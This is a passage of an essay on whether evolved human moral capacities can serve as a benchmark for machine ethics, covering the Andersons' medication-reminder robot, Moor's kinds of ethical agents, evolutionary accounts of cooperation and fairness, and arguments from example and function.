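# Whether human moral evolution can serve as a benchmark for machine ethics

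## What is being judged, and what a human benchmark could mean

Machine ethics is the study and design of machines that take moral considerations into account when they decide or act. Researchers have disagreed about what standard such machines should meet since the field's first international symposium in 2005. Some say the standard already exists in human beings, whose moral capacities evolved over a long time. That answer could mean many different things, as a small case shows.

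A care robot brings a tablet to a patient, an adult of sound mind, and she refuses it. The robot can insist by reminding her repeatedly, wait, or call a doctor. Insisting would override a decision that is hers to make, but she may come to harm if the robot waits.

The case has a real precedent. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a small humanoid robot called Nao to handle such refusals. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes how it works. A physician tells the robot when the drug is due, how much harm missing it could cause and how soon, and how much good it should do and how soon that good would be lost. As time passes, the robot uses these figures to calculate how far each possible action satisfies or violates three duties: to benefit the patient, to prevent harm to her, and to respect her autonomy, meaning her right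 to decide for herself. Reminding her too often or calling the doctor too early violates her autonomy.

The Andersons had a machine-learning program derive the rule that settles conflicts between these duties. The program generalised from a set of cases with agreed answers, which ethicists had supplied, according to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*. Under the resulting principle, the robot challenges a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. As worded, any preventable harm justifies a challenge, whereas the loss of a benefit has to be severe. If the tablet is a vitamin, little changes as the hours go by, and the robot accepts the refusal. If it is a heart drug, the robot comes back, and it e-mails the physician as the danger approaches.

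Whether that is a good way to choose depends partly on one's moral theory. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, counting everyone's welfare equally. A utilitarian robot would count the patient's health, her irritation, the nurse's time, and the resident down the hall who is waiting for a drink. Deontology is the family of theories on which morality requires or forbids some acts whatever their consequences. A deontologist may hold that a competent adult's refusal settles the matter even if she will suffer for it. Cost-benefit reasoning is a way to decide moral questions by comparing the good and bad consequences of each option, not a full ethical theory. A deontologist can use it to choose between two permissible reminders, and someone who uses it for one patient while ignoring everyone else is not a utilitarian. The Andersons'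 robot also weighs consequences, but it weighs them against autonomy, using prima facie duties, each of which can give way to another.

People also disagree about whose verdicts should count. The Andersons think that most ethicists would agree on what is permissible in narrow settings like this one, and that a machine should not decide on its own where they would disagree. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, reply that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. The reply has some force here, since a robot that may not decide about refusals will still either leave the room or stay. The Andersons also mention a 2005 proposal by Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki to mine the web for what people have considered acceptable and compute answers from the statistics, rather than start from ethicists' views. Designers, users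 and regulators have a claim too. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that an artificial agent's motivation comes from these groups, whereas a person usually has her own motives for behaving well. The patient is one of the users, and she might reasonably say that only her verdict matters.

### Kinds of ethical agent

The care robot is an artificial moral agent, that is, a program or robot whose makers built it to make moral decisions or to act within moral limits. The term alone does not imply consciousness or responsibility. It does invite dispute about what an agent is, and for that reason Tolmeijer and colleagues prefer to speak of ethical machines. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, defends the word "agent" by way of game-playing programs: the people who write a program for the board game Go cannot foresee each of its moves,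 and where designers lack that sort of prediction and control it makes sense to credit the system with decisions. (She also reserves "machine ethics" for the philosophical questions and calls the engineering "artificial morality". Others use the one name for both.)

The usual way of classifying such machines comes from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* and some of his earlier papers. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, typically safety or security. Examples are the cockpit device that warns pilots when they are near the ground and the cash machine that must pay out the right sum. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information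 about a variety of situations and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Writing in 2009, Moor had to use a fictional example for this kind, Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* also makes ethical judgments across many situations, and it has the features people usually attribute to one another: consciousness, free will, and intentionality (having mental states that are about something). Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

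Medication provides an example of each type of agent. An alarm clock that happens to remind a patient to take her pills is an ethical impact agent. A dispenser that locks after one dose is an implicit ethical agent, and Nao, with its learned principle, is arguably an explicit one within a very small domain. The nurse is a full ethical agent. However, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree. Misselhorn doubts that watches and cash machines are agents at all, since any moral quality they have comes from their users or designers. The classification is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) examines whether it captures what matters under the European Union's AI Act.

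Moor advised builders to aim for explicit agents because he thought full agency was too high a goal, at least for the time being, and implicit agency too low. Human beings are his model of a full agent, but a machine could match their decisions about medicines, case by case, without being one.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, a reference answer or level, and a rule for scoring performance against that reference. For the care robot, the tasks might be a hundred written cases in which a patient refuses medication, differing in the drug, the delay and the patient's reasons. The reference might be what a panel of experienced nurses would do in each case. The simplest score is the share of cases in which the robot's choice matches the panel's.

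A different scoring rule can reverse the result even when the robots, tasks and reference answers stay the same. Suppose robot A disagrees with the panel in ten of 100 cases, each time by calling a doctor about a skipped vitamin, and robot B disagrees in five, each time by keeping quiet about a missed dose of insulin. On simple agreement, B wins by 95 to 90. If a needless call counts as one error and a dangerous silence as ten, A has ten errors and B has fifty.

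Choosing the reference is harder than choosing the scoring rule. Moor wanted evidence about a robot's ethical competence of the same kind that people gather about one another. One could compare its decisions with those of humans, or ask it to justify them. Because humans often disagree on ethical questions, he expected the justifications to be the more credible evidence. His standard was *good* human decision-makers, who are presumably some way above average. The 2007 version of his essay describes a slightly different comparison, between the robot's decisions and human judgments about what a *robot* should do.

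What nurses do and what they want robots to do are two different reference levels. A nurse might coax a patient she has known for years and also believe that a machine should not coax anyone. A benchmark based on what nurses do would mark a robot down for holding back, while one based on what nurses want of robots would reward it for the same behaviour. Even a perfect score would not settle whether to use the machine. Moor points out that a robot may be perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal, but that she would probably still prefer to choose for herself, with good reason.

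### Three meanings of "human moral evolution" and three jobs for a benchmark

To use human moral evolution as a benchmark, someone has to derive tasks, a reference level and a scoring rule from it, and the result will depend on what they take "human moral evolution" to mean. It may refer to a *process*, natural selection acting on human ancestors, or to the moral *capacities* which that process produced, such as taking another's perspective, following norms or feeling guilt. More loosely, people use it for moral *content*, the particular judgments and rules that they now hold, which vary across cultures and over time.

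The high priority that medical ethics gives to a patient's autonomy is moral content, and probably recent. Biomedical ethics has grown in importance only since the 1960s, according to UConn Today, and that is far too short a time for natural selection to have had much effect. A doctor in 1900 had the same evolved capacities as a doctor today, but might have seen no dilemma in the case of the refused tablet.

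A benchmark can also serve three different purposes. It can be a *threshold* that decides what counts as a moral agent. Moor's idea of a full ethical agent can serve this purpose. So can a definition by the philosopher Kenneth Himma, reported by Tolmeijer and colleagues, under which a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the paradigm cases. A benchmark can instead be a *target* for design. Charisi and colleagues call it "a natural approach" to build moral machines by implementing human morality, because the machines are entering human society and have to uphold human values. They also raise the possibility of a moral theory made only for artificial agents, and point out that existing theories all assume that the agent is a human. Finally, a benchmark can *score* behaviour, as the hundred refusals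 do.

Crossing the meanings with the jobs gives nine questions about one robot and one tablet.

| | Threshold for agency | Target for design | Score for behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Process** | Must the robot have come out of something like natural selection to be a moral agent? | Should engineers breed its decision rule by variation and selection instead of writing it? | Does its way of handling refusals survive in competition with others? |
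| **Capacities** | Must it be able to take the patient's perspective, or to feel guilt? | Should engineers build those abilities into it? | How well does it work out why she refuses, compared with a nurse? |
| **Content** | Must it hold the moral views of the people around it? | Should engineers program it with the present rules of medical ethics? | How often does it choose as nurses, ethicists or patients would? |

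Some of these questions are more natural than others. Few people would make moral content a threshold for agency, because a person with appalling views is still a moral agent, and others blame her for her actions because they see her as one. Scoring the robot by process also looks odd. A design that spreads because care homes keep reordering it may be popular because it never bothers anyone, which suits the staff but could kill a patient who needs the drug.

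The answer to one of these questions seldom settles the others. A robot that looked up each case in a table of nurses' past decisions could score very well on content without understanding why anyone refuses a tablet. If it understood the patient's mind very well, it could still use that understanding to trick her into swallowing one. A robot could also meet aתpractical target without reaching the threshold for moral agency. Moor suggests that a robot without empathy might instead infer what people need from a database of human needs and the behaviour that indicates them. That could satisfy an engineer who wants patients to get good care, but somebody who thinks that moral agency requires empathy would say that the robot still falls short, however well it treats the patient.

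Some writers on machine ethics argue that the moral capacities humans evolved set the standard an artificial moral agent should meet. They reason that humans are the only undisputed moral agents, and that they became moral agents because selection gave them the capacities to notice one another's needs, keep to shared rules and live together. On this view, an artificial moral agent will have to do the same things among the same people.

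## How evolution produced human moral capacities

Natural selection spreads traits whose bearers leave more descendants than their rivals. People who share their food or risk their lives for a neighbour seem likely to leave fewer. Since the 1960s, biologists have worked out several ways a disposition to help could still persist. These mechanisms account for different capacities, so a writer's view of how morality evolved affects which capacities they treat as central to it.

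An animal can help others, however, without making moral judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates biological altruism, which raises another creature's reproductive success whatever the motive, from psychological altruism, which is deliberately benefiting others out of care for them. A worker bee that dies defending the hive is a biological altruist, though it presumably has no such motive. Even psychological altruism falls short of moral judgment, the ability to think that someone *ought* to share and to act on that thought. The entry calls sympathy and helpfulness without such judgment "proto-morality".

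### Helping relatives

Relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that disposes its bearer to help them can spread even though the bearer pays for the help. Biologists call this kin selection. William Hamilton, a British biologist, stated the condition for it in 1964, now known as Hamilton's rule:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the recipient gains. Their relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same copy of a given gene from a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If the helper loses 1 offspring and the recipient gains 3, selection favours helping a full sibling (1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1) but not a half-sibling (1/4 × 3 = 0.75). For the same loss, selection would favour helping a first cousin only if the cousin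 gained more than 8.

Kin selection can work through affection for one's children and for the people one grew up with, most of whom would in the past have been relatives, so nobody needs to calculate relatedness. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* traces both the love of offspring and the habit of favouring them over outsiders to kin selection. The resulting capacity is attachment, which includes noticing what a dependent creature needs and wanting to provide it.

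Kin selection explains less about the sense of duty. In their comment on *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite a study in which people said they would be more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. Hamilton's rule predicts this difference, and burying beetles do sacrifice some of their larvae by feeding them to the others. But people judged the two acts equally impermissible, so a concern for shared genes alone did not produce their judgment.

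### Returning favours

In 1971, the American biologist Robert Trivers explained how natural selection could favour animals that help non-relatives. An individual can gain by helping another who is likely to help in return. Biologists call this reciprocal altruism or direct reciprocity.

Suppose two people meet repeatedly, and in each round each can give up 1 point to give the other 3. If both help, each gains 2 points, and if neither does, each gains 0. After each round, they meet again with probability w. A reciprocator helps in the first round and then copies her partner's previous move, while a defector never helps.

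Two reciprocators can each expect 2 + 2w + 2w² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − w). A defector who meets a reciprocator takes 3 in the first round and nothing after that. Reciprocators can therefore hold their own against a few defectors when

2/(1 − w) ≥ 3, that is, when w ≥ 1/3.

With an even chance of meeting again, reciprocating is worth 4 and defecting 3. With a chance of one in five, reciprocating is worth only 2.5, so defectors take over. In general, for reciprocity to last, the chance of meeting again must be at least c/b, the cost of helping divided by the benefit. Hamilton's rule has much the same form, with relatedness in place of the chance of meeting again.

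The threshold explains how reciprocity lasts once it is common, but not how it began. A lone reciprocator among defectors loses 1 to each new partner and gets nothing back. To do better than defectors, reciprocators must make up more than half the population when w is 1/2, but only more than one in eighteen when w is 0.9. A few families whose members already helped one another because of kin selection might have supplied that smaller share.

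A reciprocator has to recognise individuals and remember what they did. In people, several feelings seem to serve the same function as a rule of copying a partner's last move: gratitude prompts them to return a favour, anger to withhold one, and guilt to make amends before the partner gives up on them. Reciprocity does little to sustain cooperation in large groups. If twenty people maintain a common well and one stops digging, the others can reply in kind only by stopping too, which lets the well silt up and hurts all of them.

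Reputation extends reciprocity to people who may never meet twice. Suppose helpers refuse anyone they know to be a cheat, and potential partners recognise a cheat in a share q of encounters. A cheat gains 3 in each of the other encounters, for an average of 3(1 − q), while helpers gain a net 2 from dealing with one another. Cheating therefore has no advantage once q reaches 1/3, the same threshold as before. However, refusing a cheat must not damage the helper's own reputation, so observers need to know why she refused as well as that she did.

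*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* describes how life in large groups required complex systems of social evaluation to identify likely cooperators. Judging an exchange between two other people is closer to moral judgment than resenting one's own losses. But people can gain a good reputation by looking good, so reputation alone cannot explain why anyone returns a lost purse when nobody is watching.

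### Choosing partners

Direct reciprocity also allows very unfair arrangements. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, and Ada helps Ben every round but Ben helps her only every other round. Ada averages 0.5 per round and Ben 2.5. Ada is still better off than she would be alone, so if Ben is the only partner available, she has reason to put up with him.

Partner choice is selection for fair dealing that arises because people can choose whom they cooperate with. For example, a woman might get a net benefit of 0.5 per round from cooperating with Ben, who helps only some of the time, but 2 per round with someone who always helps. If she gives up one round with Ben to find such a partner, she more than recovers the loss in their first round together. Ben gets nothing until he offers better terms, and people who keep tolerating partners like him fall behind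 those who leave.

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) argue in *A mutualistic approach to morality* that human fairness evolved through partner choice. In their account, our ancestors competed to be chosen for mutually beneficial ventures. Potential partners passed over people who offered less than others and exploited those who offered more, so the best strategy was to treat others impartially and share costs and benefits equally. As evidence, they review economic games about property, collective action, mutual help and punishment, in which players tend to divide things impartially and take account of each person's effort and talent.

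The argument holds only if partners are about equally free to leave. Curry and colleagues note that one solution in bargaining theory is to divide a resource in proportion to the parties' power, which gives equal shares only when the parties are equally powerful. If only one hunter knows how to kill a seal, the rest of the camp may have to accept his terms. Partner choice also doesn't always lead to a sense of fairness. Baumard and colleagues cite a study in which reef fish got better service from the cleaner fish that eat their parasites when the cleaners had to compete for clients, though cleaner fish presumably have no sense of fairness.

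Experiments with young children give some idea of what may be specific to humans. In *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011) tested pairs of two- and three-year-olds. The children either pulled together to bring four rewards within reach, worked separately, or found the rewards already there when they arrived. In each case one child ended up with three rewards and the other with one. Three-year-olds were much more likely to let their partner have the extra reward, making it two each, if they had worked together. Chimpanzees in a comparable task with food rarely shared, and collaborating made no difference.

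This fits the idea that fairness applies to joint ventures better than it fits a simple rule of rewarding effort, since the children who worked separately had also done equal work for unequal rewards. Three-year-olds have already been taught a good deal about sharing, so the experiment cannot show how much of their behaviour is due to selection.

Some commentators think that partner choice explains too little of human generosity. The psychologist Felix Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, accepts the general approach but thinks it fails to explain what is peculiar to humans. He suggests that the willingness to set merit aside for someone in need is essential to human fairness. For example, people feed a sick woman who can contribute nothing, even though she is a poor choice of partner. Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, argues that mutual benefit is only part of the explanation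 and adds competitive altruism, in which people act generously because it makes them more attractive partners. That could explain why people sometimes give more than an equal share, though perhaps not why they give anonymously.

Smith and Kurzban report an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other, then decided whether to split their earnings equally or three to one. The player who had done more work thought the unequal split fairer, while the other preferred equality. If people adopt whichever principle of fairness pays them better, they may be using fairness partly as a bargaining tool. They still seem to need a principle that the other side might accept.

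### Punishing bullies and cheats

Leaving does not protect people from someone strong enough to follow them and take what he wants. Christopher Boehm, an American anthropologist, therefore gave punishment a larger role. He argued that hunter-gatherer bands reversed the usual primate hierarchy because weaker members combined to keep the strong from dominating them. The economist Herbert Gintis, whose comment accompanies Curry and colleagues' article, calls this the reverse dominance hierarchy and attributes it largely to weapons. Once early humans had spears and clubs for hunting, any man could kill any other in his sleep. Physical strength no longer secured a leader's position, so leaders had to persuade instead. Weapons also made it far easier for a group to punish anyone who broke its rules.

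Boehm then argued that punishment by the group led to the evolution of conscience. Bands ridiculed, shunned, expelled and occasionally killed bullies, thieves and cheats. Over many generations, people who could not restrain themselves would have left fewer descendants. Boehm called this social selection because other people's reactions determined who did well. It would have favoured those who learned their group's rules early and internalised them, so that they felt shame or guilt at the thought of breaking one.

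Internalising rules could have served people better than following them only when they might be caught, provided that punishments were severe and people tended to underestimate the risk of being caught. Suppose an egoist would gain 3 by stealing meat and lose 50 if he were expelled for it, and he has a one in ten chance of being found out. His expected loss from expulsion is 5, which outweighs the gain. But if he wrongly puts the chance at one in twenty, he will expect to lose only 2.5, and he will steal. Someone who finds stealing repugnant would avoid that mistake.

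Punishing a bully benefits the whole group, but only the punishers take the risk. If five hunters take on a bully, a sixth who stays away gains the same freedom without risking injury. Game theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Weapons and numbers reduce the risk to each punisher but do not remove it. A bad reputation for shirkers would help sustain punishment. Group selection might also help, if bands with more willing punishers outcompeted bands with fewer.

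Gouri Suresh and Studtmann, in *The Evolution of Autonomy*, offer another solution. They use "autonomy" in Kant's sense, obeying a law one has given oneself. In their models a player can "universalise" a choice, valuing it as if everyone had made it. In the helping game above, a universaliser values helping at 2, whatever her partner does. She values defection in the ordinary way, at 3 if the partner helps and 0 otherwise. The two options are equally attractive if the partner helps two-thirds of the time, and in the symmetrical equilibrium two universalisers each help that often. They net 4/3 each on average, even in a single anonymous meeting, whereas two ordinary defectors get nothing. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann think the same disposition would lead people to take on some of the burden of punishing others. But defectors can still exploit universalisers, so the trait would spread only if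 universalisers met one another more often than by chance. They present this as a possible explanation of human cooperation and don't claim to have shown that it is correct.

Proponents of these models disagree about what came first. Baumard and colleagues argue that people were already cooperating for mutual advantage, and that morality grew out of competition for partners. Baumard has argued elsewhere that people punish to restore fairness, not to support the group. Gintis puts more weight on punishment, noting that people often punish rule-breakers at considerable loss to themselves and with no prospect of a return. He considers lethal weapons the most plausible origin of moral cooperation.

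If human moral capacities evolved mainly through partner choice, wronged people should usually walk away or ask for compensation, and rules that benefit nobody should disappear as people leave the groups that keep them. If they evolved mainly through punishment, bystanders should help punish wrongdoers, and a group could maintain almost any rule, since each member does better to conform when the others will punish her for deviating. Human societies provide examples of both. But a band that kills a bully together is already cooperating, and its members have had to trust one another with the plan. So punishment can hardly have produced the first cooperation, though it may well have made cooperation possible in larger groups and among people who could not easily leave.

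### Ayala's alternative: morality as a by-product

All the mechanisms described so far treat moral capacities, or at least large parts of them, as adaptations, meaning traits that selection favoured because of what they did. The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala held instead that selection favoured intelligence, and that the moral sense was a by-product of it.

Ayala names three conditions for ethical behaviour: a creature must be able to anticipate the consequences of its actions, make value judgments, and choose between courses of action. He considers the first the most fundamental. Pulling a trigger, for example, is a moral act only if the person can foresee that the bullet will kill somebody. Such foresight depends on the ability to see one thing as a means to another. Someone who can see that a knife is for cutting can also foresee that it would injure a neighbour. Selection would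 have favoured this ability in toolmakers whether or not they treated one another well.

He attributes the capacity to judge actions right or wrong to biology and considers it universal, like the capacity for language. He thinks particular moral norms, like English and Chinese, are largely products of culture, though he allows that biological predispositions such as parental care influence them.

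Ayala's argument about content is stronger than his argument about capacity. His three conditions may be necessary for ethical behaviour, but they do not seem sufficient. A swindler can foresee what will happen to his victims, judge the outcome excellent and choose it freely. Ayala himself defines moral behaviour as taking others into account "in a sympathetic way", but none of the three conditions requires sympathy. Darwin, whom he cites in support, thought that any animal with well-marked social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed far enough. Darwin's condition therefore includes social instincts, which kin selection and reciprocity explain.

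A mixed account is therefore possible, in which selection for cooperation produced concern for others and general intelligence turned that concern into moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that explaining how the general capacity for moral judgment arose does not explain how people came to make particular judgments. Evolved emotions may shape what people condemn even if moral judgment is a by-product. If it is an adaptation, people may still have reached some of their moral beliefs by reasoning, as they do in physics.

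### Morality as cooperation in sixty societies

If morality evolved because it made cooperation possible, then people everywhere should approve of cooperating. Curry and colleagues tested this prediction against the ethnographic record. Their theory, *morality-as-cooperation*, holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. They draw on game theory and evolutionary biology to derive seven kinds of behaviour that people in every culture should consider good: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting prior possession. The list includes bravery and deference because rivals can settle a conflict without a ruinous fight by displaying their strength or giving way to it.

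"Is It Good to Cooperate?" reports a search of an ethnographic archive for passages about the ethics and norms of 60 societies, chosen to represent the regions of the world. The search found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, which coders checked for evidence that people regarded any of seven cooperative behaviours as good or bad. In 961 of the 962 observations, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, where, according to one ethnographer, stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that a person was not afraid of others.

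Evidence of approval was far from complete, however:

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping kin | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 |

The bottom row, fairness, matters for the partner choice account, which puts fairness at the centre of morality. Curry and colleagues found fairness in only 15 per cent of the societies, partly because they counted only the division of a resource to settle or prevent a conflict and left out general praise for sharing, which was common. Their coders also agreed poorly about this category at first. The independent coder, who did not know the hypothesis, saw fairness in 148 places where the two authors who coded did not, and they settled the differences by discussion. The figure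 is therefore only weak evidence that fairness is rare, though it hardly shows that fairness is universal.

Other choices may have raised the counts. A mention of "property rights" alone counted as approval of respecting property. But societies with more pages in the archive also showed more of the seven values, so missing evidence often reflects what ethnographers happened to write down. The search for counterexamples produced an impressive, nearly unanimous result, but the archive did not allow the researchers to measure how strongly people hold these values or which one they put first when two conflict.

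The critics who commented on the article mostly objected to the theory. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that one must show both that people moralise cooperation and that they do not moralise other things. People seem to care about sex and the treatment of corpses in ways that have little to do with cooperation. He also observed that rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without a sense of right and wrong, so the demands of cooperation cannot fully explain morality. Smith and Kurzban cited rules that appear to make everyone worse off, such as the ban on killing cows in India, which they blame for overgrazing and hunger. The philosopher David Wong doubted that the seven behaviours could accommodate the value of autonomy. A patient's right to refuse a tablet, for example, is hard to fit among them unless one stretches respect for property to include her own body.

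Curry and colleagues replied that cooperation explains which harms people condemn, such as battery, and which they approve of, such as punishment and self-defence. They conceded that sexual morality needs more work. A greater difficulty is that, under their theory, people may condemn a cooperative act when it interferes with a larger form of cooperation. They explain the Chuuk thief similarly, as a case in which respect for a show of strength outweighed respect for property. Without an independent way to determine beforehand which form of cooperation is larger, a defender of the theory could explain away most counterexamples.

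### The capacities that resulted

Researchers who disagree about how human moral capacities evolved can still agree on much about what those capacities are. The table lists the main ones, the proposed explanations for each, and what remains in dispute.

| Capacity | Explanations on offer | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about others' welfare, especially that of relatives and associates | Kin selection, reciprocity | Largely agreed; its extension to needy strangers is disputed |
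| Remembering and evaluating how others behave | Reciprocity, reputation | Largely agreed |
| Foreseeing how one's actions will affect others | General intelligence, toolmaking | Largely agreed |
| Learning and following shared rules, and restraining oneself to do so | Group punishment, culture | Largely agreed; the role of punishment is disputed |
| Guilt and an internalised conscience | Reciprocity, social selection | Agreed that people have them; their origin is disputed |
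| A sense of fairness | Partner choice, autonomy | Disputed both in origin and in how widely people share one standard |
| Judging that an act is right or wrong | Adaptation for cooperation, by-product of intelligence | Agreed that people do it; disputed whether selection favoured it directly |

Researchers also disagree about which capacities make up morality and which merely accompany it. *Questioning origins* describes accounts on which emotions are essential to morality, others that combine emotions with minimal cognitive abilities, and pluralist ones that give emotions, norms and reasoning equal standing. It adds that singling out certain emotions as moral already involves an ethical assumption. The history of selection cannot establish, for example, that guilt is moral while the fear of punishment is merely prudent.

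## From evolved capacities to a standard for machines

The history of selection explains how people came to have moral capacities, but using that history as a standard for machines requires a further argument. Writers on the subject have offered or suggested three. The argument from example starts from the fact that humans are the only undisputed moral agents. The argument from function starts from what morality does for a group. The argument from origins starts from how "ought" came to exist. People often conflate these arguments, but they fail at different points.

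The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "morality". Biologists who ask how morality evolved use the word in an empirical sense, for the judgments, feelings and behaviour they observe in people. Someone who asks whether morality requires her to give money to distant strangers uses it in a normative sense, to ask how she should live, and no survey of moral codes, even her own society's, will tell her that. Each argument for the benchmark starts with morality in the empirical sense and has to reach a conclusion about what machines should be like.

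### The argument from example

1. Normal adult humans are the only full moral agents known.
2. What makes them moral agents is a set of capacities that evolved in their ancestors.
3. A new thing belongs to a kind only if it has whatever makes the known members belong.
4. So an artificial moral agent must have the capacities that humans evolved.

Moor comes close to this when he takes a normal adult human as his model of a full ethical agent, though he gives evolution no part in it. The Andersons apply a similar test to their own robots in their section of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They write that their machines lack the qualities that allow people to hold a human morally responsible, and so are not full ethical agents.

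The third premise is reasonable if one knows which features make the known members belong, but that is hard to tell from a single species. In 1850, the only things that could fly under their own power were animals with flapping wings. Anyone who had made flapping part of the test for flight would later have had to deny that aeroplanes fly. People avoided this mistake because their idea of flying did not depend on wings. Himma similarly defines a moral agent without referring to humans, as something that can choose freely, deliberate and apply moral rules. But anyone who adopts this definition no longer needs the human case as a test, because humans are then just an example of something that meets it. It would not matter if Ayala were right that they came to meet it as a by-product of intelligence.

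Humans also have features that a builder might not want to copy. They can see what is right and still act out of self-interest, and many people think responsibility requires that freedom. A builder who followed the argument from example strictly might have to make machines that can be tempted in the same way. The Andersons are glad that their machines lack this freedom. Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher who contributed to the same paper, expects artificial agents with human-level intelligence to need moral reasoning of their own, but would not give them the freedom to abandon it out of self-interest.

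A weaker conclusion still holds. If a machine had every capacity that makes a human a moral agent, it would be hard to deny that the machine was one too without some reason to think that its origin or material mattered. Those capacities would then be enough for moral agency, but they might not all be necessary.

### The argument from function

1. Human morality evolved because it sustained cooperation, so sustaining cooperation is its function.
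2. One should judge a thing that has a function by how well it performs it.
3. Machines now act among people, whose cooperation depends on morality.
4. So one should judge a machine's conduct by how well it sustains cooperation with people.

Much of this argument comes from *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, by the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. They describe morality as a pattern or function rather than a thing, much like a program that different computers can run. They accept Baumard's view that morality grew out of cooperation, and they stress that machines will have to be ethical among humans and not only among themselves. However, they offer the evolutionary findings as inspiration for machine ethics, so scoring machines by morality's function extends their view.

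Simulations by Pereira and his colleagues suggest how such scoring might work. Two programs play a repeated helping game, and occasionally one fails to help by mistake. If both simply copy the partner's last move, a single mistake sets off a run of retaliation. The researchers therefore let some programs apologise by paying compensation. A population of only apologisers can keep cooperation perfect, but it can then be invaded by fake apologisers, which accept compensation and never pay it. Apology led to high levels of cooperation only when the programs first asked each other for a commitment and the compensation was high enough to make the apology sincere. By this standard, a care robot would earn credit for admitting that it had nagged a patient by mistake and making up for it, provided that this kept her willing to deal with the robot.

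When a group creates something everyone can use, such as a well, it can ask people to agree beforehand to contribute. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that when some people refuse, limiting what they can get out of the project usually worked better than abandoning it, especially in large groups. The model treats everyone who refuses as a free rider. But a villager might refuse because the well would drain her own spring, and shutting her out would maintain cooperation among the rest just as effectively.

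The second premise is the weak point. A thumbscrew can perform its function well, just as a heart can, but that doesn't mean anyone should want the function performed. Suppose twenty households work together to seize a well from ten others, and each of the twenty gains 3 points while each of the ten loses 10. The twenty gain 60 points in total and their victims lose 100. Yet the norms of the twenty, including loyalty, bravery and deference, have been very effective at sustaining cooperation, and a robot that guarded the well for them would score highly.

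A defender could reply that the robot should sustain cooperation among all thirty households, which makes the seizure 40 points worse than leaving the well alone. But this result depends on the principle that outsiders count, which cannot be derived from the function, because selection for cooperation within groups is compatible with hostility between them. Widening the group also does not remove unfairness inside it. Ada put up with Ben's unequal terms because she had no one else to turn to.

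The function of morality is also in some doubt. If morality evolved mainly to attract partners, a good robot deals fairly with whoever it meets. If, as Boehm thought, it evolved mainly to restrain bullies, a good robot would also help the other residents stand up to the man who takes their desserts. A robot might meet the first standard very well and still fail the second completely.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, starts from a similar premise and accepts more of its consequences. She defines ethics as the whole set of behaviours that maintains a society, including those that set it apart from other societies. She grants that, by this definition, the Nazis had an elaborate system of ethics. She can still say that abolishing slavery made a society more egalitarian, or its laws more coherent, but not that it made the society more ethical in an absolute sense. Her position is consistent,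 but most people who want a moral benchmark for machines want it to measure more than how well a robot fits into the society that uses it.

Bryson also describes an experiment that makes it harder to score individual machines by the function. Yeast cells digest food outside their bodies by releasing enzymes, which take energy to make. Some strains release plenty, and others free-ride on their neighbours' enzymes. The high-producing strain makes more than the population needs, so a mixture of the two can use the food more efficiently than high-producing cells alone. If the standard is the good of the group, some of the free-riding cells deserve credit. Similarly, a ward in which every robot reports every skipped vitamin might run worse than one in which a few robots don't.

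She concludes that people should not build artificial moral agents. She accepts that a machine can take a moral action, meaning that it can have several options, recognise which one society considers better, and act on that. But she calls something a moral agent only if a society holds it responsible for what it does. Small children and dogs may know that they could have behaved better, but we still hold their parents and owners responsible. People decide both what machines are like and who is responsible for them, so no discovery about morality can settle a machine's place in society.

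She gives several reasons for keeping the responsibility with humans. Makers choose how a machine behaves, so blaming the machine would let them disown their design. A company could set up an automated entity to carry its liabilities, and bankrupting that entity would deter nobody. She also sees no good reason to make machines that compete with people, long for status or fear injury, as evolved social animals do. She takes seriously the possibility that treating a very complex and opaque machine as an agent would be the simplest way to control it, but she thinks nobody has yet shown this to be necessary.

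Pereira and Bryson roughly agree on what morality is for, but Pereira wants to build moral machines, while Bryson advises against making them moral agents. They disagree about what sort of society to have, and Bryson says explicitly that this is a normative choice.

### The argument from origins

1. Goals and purposes entered the world through natural selection.
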